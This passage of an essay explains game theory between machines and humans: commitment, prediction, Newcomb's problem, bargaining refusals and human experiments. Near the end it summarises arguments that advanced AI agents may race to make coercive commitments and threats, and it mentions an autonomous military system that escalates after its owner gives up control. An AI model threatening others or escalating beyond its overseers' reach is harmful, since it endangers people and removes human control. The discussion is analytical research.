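The machine needs data to estimate λ, and if it gets λ wrong, its odds will be wrong too. A robust commitment requires less knowledge of the human. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the follower will choose some action worth less than δ below its best one, and has the leader plan for whichever of those actions is worst for the leader. The error could have any cause. For example, the human might misjudge the odds, or the machine might have slightly wrong payoffs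 for the human.

In the U-and-D game, R has to beat L by δ to rule out L, which requires the machine to play D with probability (1 + δ)/2. The machine then gets 3.5 − δ/2 and the human gets (1 + δ)/2. With δ at 0.2, the machine plays D 60 per cent of the time and the payoffs are 3.4 and 0.6. When δ reaches 1, the machine plays D for certain and gets 3. Above 1, even certain D can't rule out L, so the machine goes back to U and is guaranteed only 2. Gan and colleagues prove that in all but degenerate games, a small δ lowers the leader's payoff by at most an amount proportional to δ. However, even a close approximation to the best robust commitment is NP-hard to compute.

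Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that in almost all games, the leader's best commitment is either a single action with one clear best answer, or a mixture at which the follower has another equally good answer that hurts the leader. This happens in the U-and-D game because the machine's payoff changes at a constant rate as it shifts its odds, as long as the human's answer stays the same. The machine therefore keeps shifting in the profitable direction until it reaches either a single action or the point where the human would switch. If it stops at a mixture, its payoff would drop suddenly if the human switched. Bulinski and colleagues also show that if the leader's payoffs are random draws from a wide range, the best commitment is unlikely to be a mixture with only a small drop.

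Von Stengel and Zamir shift the leader's commitment slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent, which is enough if the follower notices tiny differences in payoff. With several followers, the shift may not be enough even if they notice such differences, because they can settle into different equilibria among themselves, and the leader's favourite might be bad for all of them. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the leader plans for the worst of these equilibria.

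### Three pirates and eight doors

Pita and colleagues tested how a program should play when it moves first against people. They disguised the problem of guarding the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport as a treasure hunt. A program uses fixed odds to place pirates at three of eight doors. The player then picks a door, winning its reward if no pirate is there and paying its penalty otherwise. Each door has its own rewards and penalties for both sides. The players were 218 engineering students at the University of Southern California, who played 2,960 games in total. Each started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point.

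The experiment used four sets of stakes and varied what players knew about the pirates. One group had seen no earlier rounds, two others had seen 5 and 20, and a fourth saw the exact probability of a guard at each door. Pita and colleagues compared DOBSS, which computes the theoretically best odds, with COBRA, their own robust program. COBRA allowed for any choice within 2.5 points of the player's best. It could also allow for anchoring, a tendency to start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely and to give up that assumption slowly. It modeled the odds players perceive as a blend of the true odds and even odds.

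When players faced the first set of stakes and saw the exact odds, DOBSS averaged −2.19 points a game, although its predicted average was 0.39. A version of COBRA that allowed for some anchoring averaged −0.33. Only 12.5 per cent of players chose the door DOBSS predicted, the same share as would be expected if they had picked among the eight doors at random.

The stakes suggest that the players were not irrational, because the odds DOBSS used gave most of them almost no reason to choose the door it expected. By those odds, six of the doors were worth about 1.4 points each to the player, and DOBSS assumed that players would choose the one of these six that was best for the pirates. If a player chose a particular one of the other five, the pirates lost 4.57 points on average. A seventh door was worth 1 point to the player, so choosing it meant giving up about 6 cents, but the pirates lost 5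 points.

These numbers probably overstate the advantage of a robust program in general, because Pita and colleagues designed three of the four sets of stakes so that small departures from the expected choice would hurt the pirates. In the mildest of the three, DOBSS did significantly better than every other program when players knew the exact odds. The team then tried a different anchoring setting on 40 new players and got −1.35, against −1.5 for DOBSS, but they chose that setting after seeing the first results. The fourth set of stakes was zero-sum, so DOBSS was already playing the safest odds and the 2.5-point margin alone made no difference.

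Allowing for anchoring helped most when players had seen nothing. The program then did best in all four sets of stakes by assuming that players thought every door equally likely to have a guard. With the second set, this assumption raised the pirates' average from −1.46 to 0.7. Assuming some anchoring helped in three of the four sets even when players could read the exact odds off the screen. Pita and colleagues suggest that people have trouble reasoning about complicated odds, and so respond more predictably to a simpler strategy.

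They left quantal response for later work, partly because using such a model requires data on people's mistakes. Rong Yang and colleagues tried it in 2011, in a similar game with human players, and reported that it did better than COBRA.

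## What if the machine can predict the human before it moves?

In matching pennies, the machine wins 1 from the human if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A machine that can predict the human's choice copies it and wins every round. The human can prevent this by tossing a fair coin, provided the machine can't predict how it will land. The machine then matches the coin half the time whatever it does, so both sides average 0, which is the value of the game.

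The machine gains nothing from knowing the coin-tosser's strategy completely, because the odds are even. If the human instead shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the machine should always show heads, and it averages 0.2 a round. Predicting each draw helps the machine whatever the odds are. A machine that guesses right with probability a averages 2a − 1 a round, so being right 55 per cent of the time earns it 0.1 a round, or about 100 over 1,000 rounds.

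The human therefore needs a source of randomness that the machine can't access. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) imagines someone who decides by checking whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person doesn't know the answer until they do the sum, but a machine that had the number and guessed the method would know it in advance.

### How well people randomise

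Most people who play such games try to be random in their heads instead of using a coin. In the early 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines that exploited this. David Hagelbarger's machine looked for patterns in when a player repeated or switched choices. Claude Shannon built a simpler one that distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched in between. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that reaction again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Both machines won more than half their rounds against people.

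Later experiments found that people trying to produce random sequences usually switch too often, perhaps because a run of four heads looks wrong to them. The psychologists Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu reported in 1992 that people randomise better when playing against an opponent than when trying to imitate a coin, though still not perfectly.

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure with three actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If a third of the rounds were ties, it won about 41 and lost about 26 in every hundred. The program predicts a player's next move from their past moves and from data on other players. Its players presumably had no money at stake, so they may have been easier to beat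 than people trying hard.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi paid people according to their points in a two-action game. Each participant played 100 rounds against one opponent and then 100 against another. In equilibrium, both players randomise and earn the same average, but the player in one of the two roles chooses the action with the largest prize, 100 points, only a third of the time. When 64 people played each other, those in this role chose it 48 per cent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45 per cent in the second 100. Only 15 per cent of them finished ahead of their opponent.

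Another 76 people played the same game against two learning programs, knowing that their opponent was an algorithm that adapted to them. One program best-responded to how often the human had chosen each action. The other also considered how its own moves would affect what the human did next. People in the role without the misleading prize earned less against the second program than against the first. People in the role with the prize did about equally well against both programs, but worse than those in the role without it. The experimenters had tuned both programs to match average human play in the first experiment, so these results don't show how well a machine built to win would have done.

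### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

A machine can accurately predict what share of people will choose each action but still be poor at predicting what any one person will do. If fifty of a hundred people playing matching pennies always show heads and the other fifty always show tails, a machine that knows only these shares averages 0 against a person drawn at random. A machine that can recognise each person wins every round. If all hundred people toss fair coins instead, the shares are the same, but recognising individuals doesn't help.

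*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of choices in simple games. It reports 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games with two actions for each player. Each participant played 20 different games once each, against a new opponent each time, and saw no results until the end. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people who would choose each action from the game's eight payoffs.

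They then scored other theories on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the network. Nash equilibrium scored 22. A model that assumed people treat the other player's choice as random, dislike risk, and less often make mistakes that lose them more scored 82. The best models, which scored 96 and 97, allowed for deeper reasoning and let the amount of error vary from game to game, because people find the best response much more easily in some games than in others.

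A model with a score of 97 may predict fewer than 97 per cent of individual choices. If 70 per cent of people choose the top row in a game, a machine that forecasts that share perfectly will still be right about a randomly chosen person only 70 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues also left out games without an equilibrium in single actions, such as matching pennies, in which predicting the individual would be most valuable.

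A record of a person's earlier choices can help a machine predict that person's next one. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the large language model Llama 3.1 on data from psychology experiments. Each prompt contains one participant's entire session, so the resulting model, also called Centaur, can learn from that person's earlier choices (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur fits human behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing cognitive models, even on tasks that were not in its training data. But a model can fit behaviour better than other models do and still be wrong about many individual choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* makes the more cautious claim that Centaur predicts the decisions of some participants.

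A machine that moves first can often rely on the share of people who choose each response, without predicting each person's choice. In the U-and-D game, its average payoff depends on its own odds of playing U or D and on the probability that the human answers R. If it plays against many people, it only needs an estimate of how that probability changes with the odds it commits to. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues don't measure this because no player made a commitment, but a similar study could.

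### Foresight without commitment

In the U-and-D game, a machine that foresees the human's action but can't commit is no better off than one that acts last without an announced rule. The machine always plays U, so the human plays L, and the machine gets 2 instead of the about 3.5 it could get by committing to odds of playing U and D.

The table gives the machine's payoff in this game and in matching pennies.

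| What the machine can do | U-and-D game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither foresee nor commit | 2 | 0 |
| Foresee the human's action and best-reply | 2 | 1 |
| Commit to odds | almost 3.5 | 0 |
| See or foresee the action and commit to a response rule | almost 4 | 1 |

Predicting the human's move gains the machine a full point in matching pennies, where commitment adds nothing. The reverse is true in the U-and-D game. Prediction lets the machine adapt to what the human was already going to do, while commitment gives the human a reason to do something else.

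To choose a good commitment, the machine needs to predict how the human would respond to each set of odds. If the human best-responds, the machine can work this out from the human's payoffs. Predicting that the human will play L when the machine hasn't committed doesn't help it choose a commitment.

### When it pays to be predictable

Foresight can leave the machine worse off. Suppose the machine in Chicken foresees whether the human will swerve and then chooses its best reply. If it foresees that the human will go straight, it swerves, since −1 is better than −1,000. A human who knows this can go straight and get 1. Going straight then has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel, because the machine takes the human's choice as given. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. The machine can avoid it only by committing to ignore its forecast.

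Suppose the machine is right with probability a, whether a driver is disposed to go straight or to swerve, and always acts on its forecast. A driver disposed to go straight then averages a − 1,000(1 − a), and one disposed to swerve averages −a. Going straight is the better disposition only if the machine is right more than about 998 times in 1,000.

Predictability is much safer when both sides want the same outcome. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose C or D. Each gets 9 if both choose C and 7 if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 8 and the other gets 0. A human who can't rely on the machine should play C only if the chance that the machine will play C is above 7/8. If the machine foresees the human's choice, it will answer C with C and D with D, so the human can safely play C and get 9 instead of 7.

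People seem to reason a little like this even when nobody can predict them. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) describes players who choose as if the other side would anticipate their choice and make the best reply to it. Results from two experiments with three-action games were consistent with this theory, although participants tended to choose differently when this reasoning led to small payoffs. The theory requires only that people find this a convenient way to decide, not that they believe the other player can read their minds.

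In all these cases, the human takes over the leader's position, so Von Stengel and Zamir's result that leading doesn't hurt a player who can randomise now applies to the human. If the machine can predict only the human's odds, and the human can choose those odds and stick to them, being predictable leaves the human no worse off than in simultaneous play (apart from the usual trouble with ties). The human can do worse if the machine can also foresee which action the draw will produce, because the human can then commit only to single actions.

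### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example of a choice that somebody else has already predicted, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person sees two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the person and decided what to put in the opaque box, and nobody can now change the contents. It put in $1 million if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

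Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability R, people who take one box average R × $1,000,000, and people who take both average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At 90 per cent accuracy, these averages are $900,000 and $101,000. Neal points out that taking one box has the higher average at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

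Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. The money is already either in the opaque box or not, and taking the other box as well adds $1,000 in either case. So the theory recommends taking both, however accurate the predictor is. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends this answer. It grants that almost everyone who takes only the opaque box ends up a millionaire and most people who take both leave with $1,000, but its explanation is that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people.

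Both theories give the same advice before the predictor examines the person. At that stage, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, even a causal reasoner should commit to taking one box, paying to do so if necessary, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. Afterwards, the causal reasoner would like to take both, just as the machine in the U-and-D game wanted to switch to U after announcing D. Like Schelling's house buyer, a person can solve this problem with an enforceable promise, here to pay a stranger $5,000 if they take both boxes. They then no longer want to take both, and the predictor can see that the promise is the reason.

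Without such a contract, the analysis depends on what the predictor responds to. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle called Cassandra, who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that she knew what philosophy students usually choose, so she could have known the box would be empty, and evidential reasoning then also favours taking both. Causal and evidential reasoning disagree only if she thinks she is typical of philosophy students but does not know what they tend to choose.

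Neal argues that a predictor using present-day methods could predict people's choices from such categories with useful accuracy, and that people facing it should take both boxes. Cassandra's predictions depend on how students behave as a group, so one student's resolve to take a single box doesn't change what is in it.

A predictor that simulated a person's thoughts in detail would base its prediction on that individual. Neal thinks that only such a predictor could be almost perfect, and that nobody can build one today. If an accurate simulation of a mind is itself conscious, the person choosing can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends taking one box in this case. A chance of about one in a thousand of being the simulation is enough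 to outweigh the $1,000 for someone who cares what the real participant gets.

Randomising lets the human do slightly better still. If the predictor can foresee the probabilities but not the actual choice, and puts $1 million in the box whenever one-boxing is more likely, a person who takes one box with probability 0.51 always gets the $1 million. They also get the extra $1,000 in 49 per cent of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. The machine gained in the same way by playing D only slightly more than half the time. Nozick ruled out this strategy by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises.

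### What people do when an AI claims to have predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran versions of Newcomb's problem with 1,305 people. In the main version, box A held $1 and box B held $3 or nothing, supposedly depending on an AI's prediction. The experimenters gave no information about the AI's accuracy, and no AI actually made a prediction. In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only box B, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel determined its contents. In the second study, 42 to 45 per cent took only box B with the AI, compared with about 15 per cent with a random device.

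Evidential reasoning doesn't fully explain these choices. With these prizes, it supports taking one box only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, but participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also tend to do what they expect themselves to do. Taking one box reduced average earnings by about 11 per cent if box B was full and 43 per cent if it was empty.

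Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a five-round version, one group faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes and so always left box B empty. Participants saw the result after each round, yet 30.6 per cent still took only box B in the final round.

### A predictor that might still react

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, turns the problem into a game by giving the predictor a payoff, which is negative if its prediction is wrong. He also lets the person assign a probability p to the possibility that the predictor can still see the choice and change the contents of the opaque box. Write x for the amount already in that box. The person's average payoffs are:

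- one box: (1 − p)x + p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p)x + $1,000

The term with x is the same in both, so taking one box is at least as good whenever p is 0.001 or more. A predictor that knows p can therefore work out the person's choice and always fill the box correctly in advance, without examining anyone's brain. Even without knowing p, a predictor that always predicts one box is right 99.9 per cent of the time if people's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

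Weber concludes that the human benefits because the predictor cannot commit. If the predictor can still react, it is a follower, and the human's choice influences what it does. If the human is certain that the contents of the boxes are fixed, p is 0 and Weber recommends taking both boxes. His one-box answer therefore applies to a different problem from the standard one, in which nobody can change the contents. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) takes a nearly opposite view of timing, arguing that the paradox stays the same even if the "prediction" comes after the choice.

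Weber's predictor can fail against people who enjoy risk. For some values of p, such a person would take only the opaque box if they expected it to be empty and both boxes if they expected it to be full. The predictor's goal is to match the person's choice and the person's goal is to avoid a match, so the game again resembles matching pennies.

### An offer that exploits a predictable buyer

Newcomb's predictor rewards people it expects to take only one box. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who instead uses her predictions to profit from a buyer. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both sides know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

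Whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average and the buyer loses 25 cents. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends buying nothing. A causal reasoner treats the contents as fixed and knows that at least one box contains money. One of the boxes must then have at least an even chance of holding $3, so the causal reasoner values it at $1.50 or more and buys it. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as a devastating counterexample to the standard version of causal decision theory.

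The seller could still profit if she were right less than 75 per cent of the time. With 60 per cent accuracy, she could put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal reasoner would still expect to gain at least 12.5 cents from one of them, and the seller would make 10 cents on average. Any accuracy above one half is enough if she chooses the amount carefully.

A fair coin changes the result, but how much it helps depends on what the seller can foresee.

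| What the buyer does | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Chooses a box, and the seller is right 75 per cent of the time | −$0.25 |
| Tosses a coin that the seller can't foresee | at least +$0.50 |
| Tosses a coin whose result the seller foresees | −$1 |
| Tosses a coin, and the seller foresees the toss and leaves both boxes empty | −$1 |

The last row shows why an unpredictable draw may not be enough. The seller can't predict how a coin will land, but she may well be able to predict that the buyer will toss one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees a coin toss. Tossing a coin then causes the buyer to lose money, so even a causal reasoner avoids it, chooses a box without randomising and loses 25 cents on average.

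Causal decision theory also doesn't require anyone to toss the coin. A causal reasoner who thinks the two boxes are equally good is indifferent between choosing one and tossing a coin, and may break the tie by habit, which the seller can learn to predict. Evidential reasoning can give a reason to randomise. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses the story of a man who must flee to Damascus or Aleppo while Death waits in whichever city it expects him to choose. If he has a coin whose toss Death can't predict, then under evidential decision theory he should toss it, because it gives him a chance of escape.

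The coin has to be independent of anything the predictor can copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a seller who predicts the buyer's choice by simulating the buyer. If the buyer and the simulation each toss their own coin, they pick different boxes half the time, and the buyer makes 50 cents on average. If both use the same random seed, they always pick the same box, and the buyer pays $1 for an empty one every time.

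## When does refusing work, and what if both sides commit?

In the U-and-D game, playing D slightly more than half the time gives about 3.5 to the machine and 0.5 to a human who best-responds. Now suppose the machine knows that the human will play R only if D is certain, and L otherwise. The machine then gets 3 if it plays D for certain, but only 2 − q, which is at most 2, if it plays D with a probability q below 1. So it plays D for certain, and the human gets 1, twice as much as before.

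The human loses very little by this refusal, because the machine has left them almost indifferent between the two actions. When the machine plays D 50.1 per cent of the time, R is worth 0.501 to the human and L is worth 0.499. Answering L instead of R lowers the human's payoff by 0.002 and the machine's from 3.499 to 1.499. The machine loses even more from a refusal under the response rule that gave it 3.99. Under that rule, R is worth 0.01 to the human and L is worth 0, so refusing lowers the human's payoff by 0.01 and the machine's by 2.99.

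The human loses more by refusing as the machine offers more. Answering L lowers the human's payoff by 2q − 1, which is 0.5 when D has a 75 per cent chance and 0.98 when it has a 99 per cent chance. A human who insists on certainty must therefore be willing to lose nearly a full point by refusing a 99 per cent chance. A human who demands less can stick to the demand more easily but gets a lower payoff from it.

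| What the machine knows about the human | Machine's best commitment | Machine's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-responds | D just over half the time | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers R only if D has at least a 75% chance | D 75% of the time | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Answers R only if D is certain | D | 3 | 1 |
| Always plays L | U | 2 | 1 |

Some commitments are more harmful to refuse than others. In Chicken, a driver who faces a car without a steering wheel loses 1 by swerving and 1,000 by going straight, so refusing to swerve increases the loss by 999.

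### Partial refusal

The human can deter a commitment without answering L every time, as long as the machine gets less from committing than the 3 it would get from D. If the human answers R with probability r, the machine averages 2 − q + 2r, which is below 3 whenever r is below (1 + q)/2.

Suppose the machine plays D 75 per cent of the time and the human answers R 87 per cent of the time. The machine averages 2.99, so it would have done better by always playing D. The human loses about 0.065 on average, compared with 0.5 for a complete refusal. Partial refusal also does much less damage if the machine goes ahead. But it works only if a difference of 0.01 is enough to change the machine's choice, so a cautious human would answer R somewhat less often.

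### When the machine has to know

Refusal can influence the machine only if the machine, or its designers, learn of it before committing.

Committing to D is better for the machine if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the human will insist on certain D. The machine doesn't have to be sure that the human will refuse, just as a minority of cautious people was enough to make it play D more often.

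The human must also be able to carry out the refusal. Subgame perfection rules out refusing because it requires each part of a plan to be a best response when the time comes. Once the machine has committed to a 75 per cent chance of D, R is worth 0.75 to the human and L is worth 0.25. A machine that reasons backward from this point expects R and ignores anything the human announced.

Refusing may still make sense if the human has later games to think about. The human loses 0.5 by refusing the 75 per cent offer. If the machine then switches to D, the human gains 0.25 in every later round and has recovered the loss after two. Schelling observes that a union bargaining with many employers can stake its reputation in this way, while an employer that deals with no other union can't. An insurance company can likewise threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has future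 accidents to think about. For this kind of commitment to work, others have to see both the initial demand and the final result, or there is no reputation to lose.

Another reply is that the table may leave out part of what the human cares about. Suppose the human resents accepting anything short of certain D, and this resentment lowers their utility by 0.2. L is then a best response whenever the chance of D is below 60 per cent, and subgame perfection no longer rules out the refusal. If resentment lowered their utility by more than 1 point, the human would refuse everything except certain D. People turn down small offers in bargaining experiments, though not always for this reason. Schelling notes that someone can pretend to be vengeful, but that appearing vengeful is probably easiest for people who really are.

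The human can also give the decision to someone else. Schelling's examples include a firm that sends a collection agency after its debtors so that it can't hear their pleas, and a government whose negotiators are bound by a law that the legislature can't change in time. The human could use a second program that plays R only if the machine plays D. The machine then faces a rule that stays fixed even when refusal would mean a large loss for the human.

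Finally, long before the game began, the human may have become the sort of person who refuses. As in Newcomb's problem, a person benefits from having the disposition when the other side makes its prediction, even if acting on it later is to their disadvantage. This works only if the machine can detect the disposition.

All four replies put the human's response rule in place before the machine chooses, which in effect makes the human the leader. But the human may not be the first to commit.

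### Threats that nobody receives

A human can sometimes keep the machine from lowering their payoff by not learning its strategy. If the human can't see the machine's odds in the U-and-D game, and the machine knows this, the machine gains nothing by playing D. It plays U and the human plays L, as in simultaneous play. The machine gets 2 and the human gets 1, half a point more than if the human had seen the odds.

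Schelling gives examples of threats that fail because nobody receives them. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and threatening a child who is crying too loudly to hear has no effect. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him. Her arrival gives Angelo someone to threaten, so she would have been better off staying away. Schelling also suggests a "perhaps impractical" law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper has nobody to ask for a ransom.

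Refusing to receive a threat works only if the threatener knows the message won't arrive. Otherwise they may make the threat, get no response, and have to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Schelling suggests that soldiers sent to control a riot should be strangers to the crowd, and that the crowd should know it. In the U-and-D game, a machine that wrongly believes the human is watching may play D 50.1 per cent of the time. If the human plays L without looking, the machine gets 1.499 and the human 0.499, both less than they would have got without any commitment.

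Not looking is also a bad idea when the commitment would have helped both players. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a human who can't see the machine's claim is back in the game where both claim $2, and gives up more than $96.

Being out of reach has another advantage, according to Schelling. A bargainer who can't receive messages can't be deterred from committing by news that the other side has already committed. This is useful as long as only one side is out of reach.

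### When both sides commit

In Chicken, if both drivers throw away their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash and each gets −1,000. Either commitment would have worked on its own. The drivers would have done better if neither had been able to commit, or if one had been slower to commit.

How often rational drivers take this risk depends on how bad a crash would be. If each driver's payoff from a crash is −c, with c above 1, and the other payoffs are unchanged, then in the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes straight with probability 1/c. Both therefore go straight one time in four when c is 2, and one time in a million when c is 1,000. Schelling remarks that the possibility that both sides will commit at once itself deters commitment, and this deterrent is evidently stronger when the crash is worse.

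The U-and-D game can also end in a crash. If the machine commits to answering L with D while the human irrevocably commits to L, the machine gets 1 and the human gets 0, the lowest payoff in the table for each. If the machine instead commits to D just over half the time and the human plays L, insisting on certain D, the machine gets about 1.5 and the human about 0.5. Partial refusal would harm the machine much less. If the human answers R about three quarters of the time, the machine gets just under 3 and the human still gets about 0.5.

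Machines may make such collisions more likely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne imagines a military system that can escalate a confrontation by itself and whose owner gives up the ability to intervene. Switching it on might intimidate an adversary, but not one who has just switched on a similar system. Payne adds that neither system feels fear the way a person does, so it isn't clear when either would back down.

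### Why bargainers make incompatible demands

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford showed that two people in Schelling's position may not ask for less, even if both are rational and can foresee all this. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a slightly simpler version of his model. Two players each demand a share of a sum of money. If the demands are compatible, each gets what they asked for plus half of anything left over. If not, each privately learns whether they can back down. With some probability, backing down would cost them more than the whole sum, so they are stuck with their demand. Otherwise, backing down is free. Each then either sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer.

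Suppose the sum is $100, each player has a 20 per cent chance of being stuck, and both plan to ask for $50. One of them considers asking for $65 instead.

| What happens | Probability | Payoff to the player who asks for $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other player can back down | 16% | $65 |
| Only this player can back down | 16% | $50 |
| Both can back down, and do | 64% | $57.50 |
| Neither can back down | 4% | $0 |

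Asking for $65 yields $55.20 on average, so it beats asking for $50. The other player will give in if free to do so, because accepting is worth $41 on average, while holding out for $50 is worth at most $40, since the first player may be stuck. An equal split is therefore not stable. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. Even when the players are almost certain to be stuck, they can make incompatible demands in equilibrium and very probably lose everything.

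Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen got an even bleaker result in 2008 from a model in which chance alone decides whether each attempt to commit succeeds. Suppose two players divide $100, each attempt has an even chance of success, and players who are both free split the money equally. If neither tries to commit, each gets $50. If only one tries to commit to taking the whole sum, that player averages $75 and the other $25. If both try, each averages $37.50, because a quarter of the time both succeed and the money is lost. Trying is better whatever the other player does ($75 against $50, or $37.50 against $25), so both try and average less than if neither had, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

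The result depends on a greedy demand being as likely to stick as a modest one, which Dutta argues is often unrealistic. If I demand nearly everything, my opponent gains little by conceding and will accept a larger loss to hold out. Dutta lets the loss from backing down take any value in a range, and has both players learn each other's loss almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Dutta's example is a political dispute in which each leader's supporters react to the demands and opinion polls show how much a retreat would hurt. If both players face the same uncertain loss, disagreement disappears, because the player with the smaller demand gets their way and each wants to be that player. It also disappears when the losses are independent and tend to be large enough.

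Software seems closer to the pessimistic models. Negotiators can often find a middle course between standing firm and surrendering, and Schelling describes how they help each other do so. Someone who needs an excuse to concede can reinterpret a vague demand for "proportionate contributions". They can't do this when a minimum share is written into a program's code and the program's owner can't change it.

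Commitments do less damage when they wear off. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both sides begin with incompatible commitments and agree only after one side's commitment lapses, so agreement is delayed but not prevented. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both players lose the power to commit, outcomes approach a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement with the largest weighted product of the two sides' gains.

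### What bargainers did in a laboratory

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), Chlaß and Miettinen tested refusal and mutual commitment with 288 students in Jena. A proposer suggested how to divide 12 euros. If the responder rejected the proposal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum, which the proposer then saw. In another, both could commit at the same time. Each student played 16 rounds against different opponents.

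If everyone cares only about money, a responder who can commit should insist on 10 euros, because the proposer does no better by refusing. No responder did this, and their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, with most close to an equal split. When both players could commit, the theory's preferred prediction was that proposers would not, since they lose nothing by waiting to see the responder's minimum. Proposers committed anyway, also mostly to an equal split.

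So the collisions that Crawford's model predicts mostly did not happen. In later rounds, the students agreed almost every time in both versions with commitment, though many still failed to agree when nobody could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the results. The obvious midpoint of 12 euros must also have helped, since both sides can commit and still agree if they refuse the same divisions.

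### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can control the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible, before it has had time to think.

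Which commitment comes first depends on what each agent knows when it decides, not on the date, because an agent gives in to the commitments it knows about at that point. A program finished in June can still come before one finished in March if its designers never looked at the March program and the March program was built to predict and accommodate later ones.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other judges by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully.

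The two standards can lead to very different splits. Suppose A and B divide $100, but B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution, with equal weights, gives each of them $50, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, two thirds of the most each could gain. If A refuses anything less than $66.67 and B anything less than $50, they need $116.67 to satisfy both. This conflict can arise without greed, because each refuses only what it considers unfair, much like the human who insists on certain D.

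Kokotajlo argues that the incentive to commit early pushes a system to act before it is clever enough to see the problem and choose a better commitment. All the agents would gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people by arguing that software can commit more easily and credibly, may be harder to retaliate against, and may give little weight to its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and says he holds his claims weakly.

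Others have proposed that an agent should adopt a policy under which nobody gains by racing it. The refusing human follows such a policy, and it works if the other side learns of it in time and has no similar policy of its own. But the agent still has to decide what counts as racing, possibly before it knows whom it will meet.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Schelling's unreachable bargainer uses the same tactic, and two agents who both use it will commit without knowing what the other has committed to. The essay's author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument but kept a narrower claim, that the proposed solution may stop a small overlap between commitments from growing into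 a disaster. Partial refusal might do this in a simple game. If A and B each rejected a slightly unfair offer only often enough to make it unprofitable, a disagreement about what was fair would prevent only some agreements.

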